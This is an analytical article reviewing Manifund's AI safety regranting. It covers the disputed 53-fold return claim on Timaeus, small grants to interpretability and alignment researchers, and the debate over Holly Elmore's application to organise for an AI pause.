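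Coefficient Giving granted Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the organisation needs. The base grant includes a small regranting budget.

### The 53-fold return

Manifund (2026) used this grant to argue that its early support for Timaeus had been extraordinarily successful. It credited Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million. It divided this by the $599,700 that Timaeus had raised in 2023 to get a multiple of 53, then applied that multiple to its own $143,000. The result was $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting to date. Manifund repeated the claim in *Regranting in 2026* (2026), an appeal for new donations.

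The 20% is a guess. Manifund considered it conservative because four of Resolution's seven named founders came from Timaeus. But Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) described Resolution as led by Geoffrey Irving, who came from the British institute, and did not mention Timaeus.

Only the first row below is Manifund's. The others are new arithmetic using its figures, with different assumptions.

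| Assumption | Multiple | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the full $160 million (Manifund's calculation) | 53 | $7.6 million |
| 20% of the $108 million base grant | 36 | $5.15 million |
| 10% of the full grant | 27 | $3.8 million |
| 50% of the full grant | 133 | $19.1 million |
| 20% of the full grant, with dilution | 27 | $3.9 million |
| 20% of the base grant, with dilution | 18 | $2.6 million |

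With the base grant alone, the result falls just below the regranting budget. Dilution lowers it further, because a startup normally issues new shares when it raises money, leaving earlier investors with a smaller part of the company. Manifund assumed that an imaginary Timaeus would sell the same proportion of itself each year, but did not reduce the early donors' stake accordingly. The last two rows assume that new investors received 20% in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, which leaves the first donors with about half of their original share. If new investors received more than roughly 12% a year, the result would fall below the budget even with the full grant. Manifund's figure would need no adjustment for dilution if the founders had sold some of their own shares instead of issuing new ones.

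This multiple, like Apollo's, is a weak measure of impact because it only counts money. The $160 million is the cost of research that Resolution has yet to do. Its founders say that all of their approaches could fail, and the multiple would be the same if they did. It also depends on the judgement of a single funder, Coefficient Giving, which was expanding rapidly at the time. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Dividing the multiple of 53 by that roughly sixfold increase reduces it to about nine.

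Manifund's share of the credit is also uncertain. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have got its later funding anyway. Hoogland was "pretty sure" that Manifund's public support played a significant role in winning money from SFF and others, but he had applied to SFF before Manifund's regrantors committed.

### Starting sooner

Manifund's better argument for the grant is that it saved time. Hoogland said the money let his team start months earlier. Manifund cited *AI 2040*, a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research. Manifund argued that if the companies are that close together then, helping a safety project start three months earlier is very valuable. Coefficient Giving similarly says of its own grants that money now is worth more to organisations than money in two years, because they need time to hire and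 plan.

This argument fits what the grant did, but some of the time gained by starting early can be lost later. By February 2024 Timaeus was short of senior researchers, and extra months in 2023 would not necessarily have helped it find them sooner. The months saved are most valuable if early results attracted people and money sooner, as Hoogland believes they did.

### Repaying early funders

Manifund wants donors who find good projects early to gain more influence over later funding. Chen recalled in *What happened to impact markets?* that Manifund began with an explicit mandate to create impact markets, an idea that had fascinated him and Scott Alexander. In an impact market, investors back charitable projects and later funders pay for the ones that succeed. Manifund argued that if such a market had existed, its regrantors could have sold their stake in Timaeus when it merged and spent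 the proceeds on new projects.

A commenter on Manifund's post suggested a simpler arrangement. If a small funder gave a project $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later granted it $500,000, the project would use $50,000 of that grant to repay the small funder. Small funders now have a reason to avoid projects that a large funder would probably support anyway, but repayment would give them a reason to fund those projects quickly. The commenter thought this would be useful if small funders were faster and achieved more per dollar. Another participant compared the idea to SFF's speculation grants, which work similarly, but preferred a system that could repay any early donor to an excellent project without requiring the donor to join a particular scheme.

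Repaying Manifund's $143,000 would have taken less than a tenth of one percent of Resolution's grant. But a funder repaid only for its successes still loses money on its failures, so its budget would shrink over time, whereas an impact market could pay enough for a success like Timaeus to cover many failures. Both systems would also encourage small funders to guess what Coefficient Giving will like. Regranting is supposed to find projects that large funders miss, but a regrantor would get nothing back for funding a good project that large funders continued to miss.

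## Small grants to individuals, and the dispute over Holly Elmore's application

The August roundup also reported six smaller AI safety grants of $2,500 to $60,000. Most went to individuals not backed by an established organisation, and the funders were often more confident in the person than in the research.

### Neuronpedia

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who had founded several apps, built Neuronpedia as a puzzle game. Lin wanted it to be the Wikipedia of AI interpretability, written by players who needed no technical knowledge. A player saw passages of text that strongly activated one neuron in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and guessed what the neuron responded to. A program scored the guess by using it to predict the neuron's activity. GPT-4 had already produced explanations for these neurons, but Lin thought they weren't very good and hoped people could improve on them.

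Lin had a working version before he asked for money, which impressed Chen. Chen gave him $2,500 from his own regranting budget as a reward for work already done, and guessed that the work would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 on the open market. He explained his reasons on the project's Manifund page, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*. Web apps were among the things he felt most confident judging, and he found this one polished. He was much less sure that the game would catch on, and less sure still that it would help with AI safety. Anton Makiievskyi, a donor who volunteered for Manifund, enjoyed the game but couldn't see how naming neurons would make AI safer.

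The game collected about 20,000 explanations, but interpretability researchers were turning to another method. Many thought that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the neuron hard to label. They began to use sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to represent a model's internal activity as a combination of features. Training pushes a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct that activity using only a few features at a time from a long list. People can often recognise what a feature represents, such as words beginning with M.

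Lin gave up the game and rebuilt the site as a tool for researchers. With Joseph Bloom, who received another of the six grants, he put about 295,000 features online, each with a page about what activated it. By February 2024 he had spent all his funding and was paying for the site himself. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) then supported it, followed by other funders including SFF and OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants. According to Manifund, Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use Neuronpedia's infrastructure.

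Chen later called this "one of my most prescient grants". He was right about Lin, but he had paid for a game that Lin abandoned, and he had said at the time that he couldn't judge the game's value for safety. The money probably made little difference, because another funder soon approved $25,000 for Lin, ten times as much. But Manifund was the first to fund him, and Lin thanked it for that when he closed the project page.

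### Joseph Bloom

Manifund has credited two different people with Bloom's $25,000. Its August roundup named Dylan Mavrides, an independent donor, while its 2026 appeal names Marcus Abramovitch. Each gave $25,000. Bloom's transaction record on the site lists both gifts and six small ones, totaling $51,400, so each of Manifund's accounts leaves out about half the money.

Abramovitch gave first, using half of his original budget. He noted that Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, had made Bloom his top choice in the Nonlinear Network, a shared pool of applications to AI safety funders. Bloom also helped maintain TransformerLens, a popular software package for interpretability, and taught at ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers. Abramovitch wondered only whether Bloom would do better in a team, where he would have a mentor, and Nanda apparently thought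 he would. Bloom replied that he planned to look for a mentor, and that another respected researcher thought he might be learning more on his own. DeepMind had recently interviewed him for a job and turned him down.

Bloom first studied small models trained on records of an agent moving around a simulated grid. He and Jay Bailey found some of a model's internal representations of the grid and changed them. He then worked with Matthew Watkins on how a language model, which receives text in chunks rather than letters, represents spelling. They could delete a letter from the model's representation of a word, but the model then tended to predict a later letter from the same word. Bloom concluded that even after researchers find a concept inside a model, they may struggle to predict what will happen when they change it.

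In his progress report on Manifund, he wrote that the work in these months had gone more slowly than he expected and that other people's advances may have made some of it redundant. He did not feel he could claim to have done much for alignment or interpretability. He had bet that language models would be harder to interpret than they turned out to be.

He therefore asked Abramovitch and Mavrides whether he could switch to sparse autoencoders, and they agreed. Nanda supervised him through the MATS training programme. Bloom trained a set of sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 Small and released them with his code. He considered them the best public ones since Anthropic's paper on the method. Manifund also says he released SAE Lens, a software library for this work, and partnered with DeepMind on Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. He now leads work on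 model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. ML Anthology lists eight of his papers, including a 2025 study of how sparse autoencoders can split features or absorb one into another.

Abramovitch rated the grant "10/10", which seems fair for its effect on Bloom's career, though the research he originally proposed achieved little. The money gave him time to learn and let him change direction when a better method appeared. His most useful work came after he had found a mentor, which supports the doubt that Abramovitch and Nanda had raised. Lightspeed also deserves some of the credit, since it had given Bloom enough for another six months and probably paid for some of the later work that Manifund lists.

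The grant also changed how Abramovitch chose other grants. When he gave the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan $4,800 some months later, he cited Nanda's endorsement and said that following Nanda's advice had worked out "fantastically" with Bloom.

### Abramovitch's bet on Lisa Thiergart

Abramovitch made a similar bet on Lisa Thiergart, who proposed an experiment with David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad. Thiergart had helped show that adding a vector, a list of numbers, to a language model's internal activity can steer what it writes. She and Dalrymple wanted to test whether a simple mapping could connect that internal activity to human brain activity.

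They planned to scan about 25 people, each using a screen and keyboard for an hour, and then to look for such a mapping. If they found one, developers might be able to steer a model to represent a particular person's opinions more accurately. Developers might also train the models that score an AI's behaviour to reproduce human brain states, hoping to make the scores more reliable in unfamiliar situations. Manifund's *Activation vector steering with BCI* (brain-computer interface) lists a full budget of $244,000. Abramovitch gave $15,000 and Evan Hubinger matched it, which together covered about an eighth of the cost.

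The roundup quoted five of Abramovitch's reasons, four of them mainly about people. Thiergart could clearly explain why the project was worth doing. She was talented and wanted to lead projects. Dalrymple was known for his insight and had suggested the experiment before seeing the first results on steering. Reviewers in the Nonlinear Network had praised Thiergart for two proposals, and she was more excited about this one. The fifth reason was about the research. Abramovitch thought the field needed more methods, and early results on steering looked promising.

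The roundup left out his reservations, which mattered more here than in most grants. He had written on the project page that he lacked the background in alignment and neurotechnology to judge well whether the experiment was worth doing. He called the grant "far more of a bet on the people than on the project". He also found it expensive and worried that it might distract Thiergart from her other work.

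A grant to an individual can succeed if the person is free to switch to better work, as Bloom was. Thiergart needed a scanner, ethical approval and volunteers before she could learn anything, and $30,000 could not pay for all that. In early 2024 she told Abramovitch that the project had not raised the minimum it needed and so had not started. The money was still in her account, and she expected to decide by the end of March whether to raise more, switch to something cheaper or return it. Abramovitch appreciated her honesty and remained "bullish" about her.

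The project page has no final report, and it is unclear what happened to the $30,000. Under a Kickstarter-style minimum, the money would have gone back to the donors. Manifund evidently still thought well of Thiergart, because it made her a regrantor in 2025.

### Disempowerment, hackathons and "Alignment is Hard"

Hubinger was stricter with junior researchers who worked independently, and looked for an experienced mentor to oversee them. His largest grant to such researchers in the roundup was $60,000 to Damiano Fornasiere and Pietro Greiner, two mathematics students. Senior researchers at Google DeepMind, including Tom Everitt and Victoria Krakovna, had agreed to work with them.

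The students wanted to define mathematically what it means for one agent to disempower another, so that developers could detect such behaviour and train models to avoid it. Manifund's *Agency and (Dis)Empowerment* sets out two preliminary definitions. In the first, a person loses power if an AI system's behaviour stops them from making a choice that would have served them better. In the second, a person loses power if they must spend effort securing something they could otherwise have left alone. Someone who has to keep guarding their files against a program is disempowered by this second definition, even if the files stay safe.

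Hubinger doubted that a mathematical definition of agency would be very useful, though he thought it might help researchers build tests for agency in AI models. The students also warned that a formula for disempowerment could be used to train a model to disempower people.

Fornasiere and Greiner later reported that they had spent three periods working in London with the DeepMind researchers, compared several definitions and begun preparing a conference paper. No final report or published paper is known. They then received $10,000 through Manifund to move to Montreal and work full-time on AI safety. The earlier grant therefore seems to have helped them enter the field, which was not its stated purpose.

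Esben Kran's organisation, Apart Research, runs hackathons, short events at which participants attempt a piece of AI safety research. The hackathons were explicitly meant to bring people into the field. Makiievskyi and the regrantor Renan Araujo each gave $5,000 towards five of them. Araujo had run one that April and thought it was well organised. He wanted someone more technical to assess the research produced, but he thought the events were mainly valuable for finding talented people.

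Kran reported on Manifund's *Six-month support for a Program Manager to organize and execute international AI* page that the money had partly supported further hackathons, which Apart ran with other AI safety institutions. By November 2025, Apart Research had held 45 hackathons with more than 5,000 participants, who submitted 485 research reports. It also counted 30 placements at other organisations across its programmes. That is fewer than one placement for every 160 hackathon participants, although hackathons cost little per person and a few good recruits might justify them. SFF was also supporting Apart, so it's impossible to attribute any particular recruit to Manifund's $10,000.

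Alexander Bistagne's "Alignment is Hard" was the only one of the six grants funded entirely by independent donors. Bistagne withdrew $6,000, which came from three gifts. According to his Manifund profile, he applies computational complexity, the mathematical study of how hard problems are to solve, to AI systems whose inner workings are hidden. He believes nobody can feasibly align such a system after it has been built.

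One of the donors, Greg Colbourn, had a political purpose. He hoped that research like this would convince experts that large language models are uncontrollable, and that existing ideas about product recalls could then lead to a de facto worldwide halt. That was a lot to expect from a small theoretical project. A proof that alignment is impossible in the hardest imaginable cases would not show that it is impossible for the models companies build.

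### Elmore's application

Colbourn had also covered two months of Holly Elmore's expenses while she worked more directly for a halt. Elmore had left Rethink Priorities, a research organisation where she had studied wild animal welfare. In July 2023 she applied on Manifund for $85,000 to spend six months organising a public movement for a moratorium on the most advanced AI. Of this, $50,000 was for her salary and taxes, and the rest was for travel, events, supplies and a reserve.

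Elmore (2023) argued that AI safety had an "inside game" but no "outside game". In animal welfare, she wrote, groups that negotiate with companies for larger cages benefit from groups like PETA, which publicly demand much more. AI safety researchers had no such pressure behind them. Several had told her they were afraid to annoy AI companies because the companies might stop cooperating with their organisations. She asked how good safety tests could be if their designers had to avoid upsetting the companies. Her question was a serious objection to the strategy behind Manifund's largest grant, to Apollo, since Apollo needed the companies' permission to examine their models closely.

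Elmore thought the public was ready to listen. The Future of Life Institute had recently published an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and she believed the response showed that a moratorium was popular. She wanted to build a group of voters who understood the main issues without being experts, as the environmental movement had done. She admitted that she knew little about machine learning. She also discussed the technical objection she considered most serious, which was that if a moratorium stopped companies from using more computing power but algorithms kept improving, AI might leap forward dangerously when the moratorium ended.

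The application posed a legal problem for Manifund, a 501(c)(3) charity. American law limits how much such charities can spend on lobbying and bars them from supporting political candidates. Elmore revised the proposal on 7 July to include only activities that a 501(c)(3) could fund, but some of them might still have counted towards Manifund's lobbying limit. Chen was still working out how much Manifund could pay for when he published the first roundup eight days later. In the meantime, Elmore had set up a GoFundMe page to raise money from individual donors.

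### The argument over Chen's praise

In that roundup, Manifund listed Elmore's application among its favourite projects in need of money. Chen wrote that Elmore had "a stellar track record" at Rethink Priorities and in Harvard's effective altruism group, and praised her blog.

A commenter named Zach, who described himself as a fan of Elmore, called this hagiography. He thought her published work at Rethink Priorities was typical, and he doubted that Chen knew much about what she had done at Harvard. Chen had also taken her GoFundMe page as a sign of entrepreneurial spirit, and Zach replied that setting one up was hardly evidence of success.

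Another commenter found this needlessly aggressive, since readers could see that the newsletter was meant to show everyone at their best. Zach answered that the newsletter was also a request for donations, which made him uncomfortable with its one-sidedness. Chen asked what practical difference the disagreement made, and said he expected anyone who funded Elmore to be happy with the decision a year later. Zach said he was objecting to how Chen had presented the evidence. He expected Elmore to mostly fail, as most advocacy does, but he also expected Chen to think afterwards that the grant had been reasonable.

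Chen called the objection "a really weird nitpick". He said his praise was openly subjective and he would not change it. Another commenter said promotional descriptions made them less likely to give, because they had no time to check how much Manifund exaggerated and did not know its record well enough to trust it. They would be happier to rely on Manifund's judgement later if its descriptions proved accurate now.

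Elmore took no offence. She more or less agreed with Zach about her work at Rethink Priorities, which she did not consider unusually impactful, and said she had lost confidence in wild animal welfare as a cause. She thought questioning this kind of praise was important when money was involved, but she appreciated Chen's confidence and didn't think he had done anything wrong.

Zach had the better argument. Elmore's application was more balanced than Chen's summary of it, because she mentioned projects at Harvard that had fizzled out and a doctorate finished with a deliberately minimal dissertation. Chen's summaries of other grants had the same fault. They quoted the reasons for funding Farrugia-Roberts, Thiergart and the disempowerment paper but left out the doubts that Gleave, Abramovitch and Hubinger had published beside them. In Chen's defence, Manifund prompted regrantors to write down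 those doubts and published them on the project pages, where a careful donor could find them.

### What Elmore built, and what Becker learned

The regrantor Joel Becker gave Elmore $2,500, about 3% of what she had asked for, at a time when few funders would support her. She later founded PauseAI US, a non-profit that campaigns to halt advanced AI development. Foom Magazine's *The moral critic of the AI industry* dates its founding to 2023 or 2024 and describes her as an important figure in the campaign for a pause. She then hired a director of operations and an organising director. One donor later gave PauseAI US $90,000 through Manifund, more than Elmore had originally requested. Becker's grant can't have paid for much of the organisation's growth.

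Becker deliberately looked for projects that other funders might avoid because they were too small, too political or run by unknown people. He sometimes gave a small amount to signal interest without fully endorsing a project, hoping other funders would act sooner. He was the first donor to nearly all of his eight grants, which totalled $51,000, and most of the recipients later raised significant money elsewhere. The main exception at the time was ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology to which he gave $17,550. It has since won grants from several funders, including Coefficient Giving.

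Becker was less pleased with his network. He had expected to find projects through his many professional contacts, but only one of the eight grants came from asking them for recommendations. He suspected that people seldom look for opportunities on someone else's behalf. He also suspected that good ideas come up more often in person, and he had spent an unusually isolated year. His budget was also too small for the most ambitious suggestions, such as paying a talented person to start an organisation.

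Becker made one other grant because of something he already knew privately. Robert Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious, had experiments in mind but was unsure whether to ask for the desk and the access to AI models he needed. Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time so that he could do research instead of applying for jobs. A year later, Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for signs relevant to its welfare. Regranting is supposed to find opportunities like this, though this was the only one of its kind that Becker found.

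He also worried about giving regrantors larger budgets. A regrantor's first few grants can look unusually good because they go to the best opportunities that person knows about, leaving weaker ones for any further money. He thought a central funder with a wider supply of applications would run into this problem more slowly. He was less concerned about adding new regrantors, who would bring their own opportunities.

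### Regrants that fitted less well

Manifund's 2025 review of its grants found most fault with large ones. Richardson picked out three regrants, none of them from the 2023 roundups, that he thought were a poor fit for the programme:

- Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had helped to launch the Future Fund's regranting programme, gave $200,000 to the research organisation Epoch AI for a confidential test of AI capabilities. Richardson disliked the secrecy and worried that such tests could help companies to improve their models faster.
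- Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publishing project at the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. Richardson thought that donors who valued Hendrycks's own work could simply give to his organisation.
- Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French policy organisation. Richardson thought it might be growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders. Gleave defended the grant, pointing out that few such groups had made any headway in the European Union and that this one could not take money from Open Philanthropy.

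Besides the large sums and well-funded recipients, Chen noticed that each of these grants came from a single, very busy regrantor. He added that people are often busy because they are good at what they do. Hendrycks objected to being included because the publication, AI Frontiers, was only a couple of weeks old. He suggested that Manifund judge him by an earlier grant with similar features, which had helped create a test of AI models' knowledge of dangerous weapons. Manifund now counts that $190,000 grant among its greatest successes, which is some reason to use Chen's warning signs cautiously.

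Thiergart's grant showed none of the signs on Chen's list. Two regrantors made it, the sum was modest, and no wealthy organisation backed her. It stalled because the experiment cost eight times what they gave, a risk the list does not cover.
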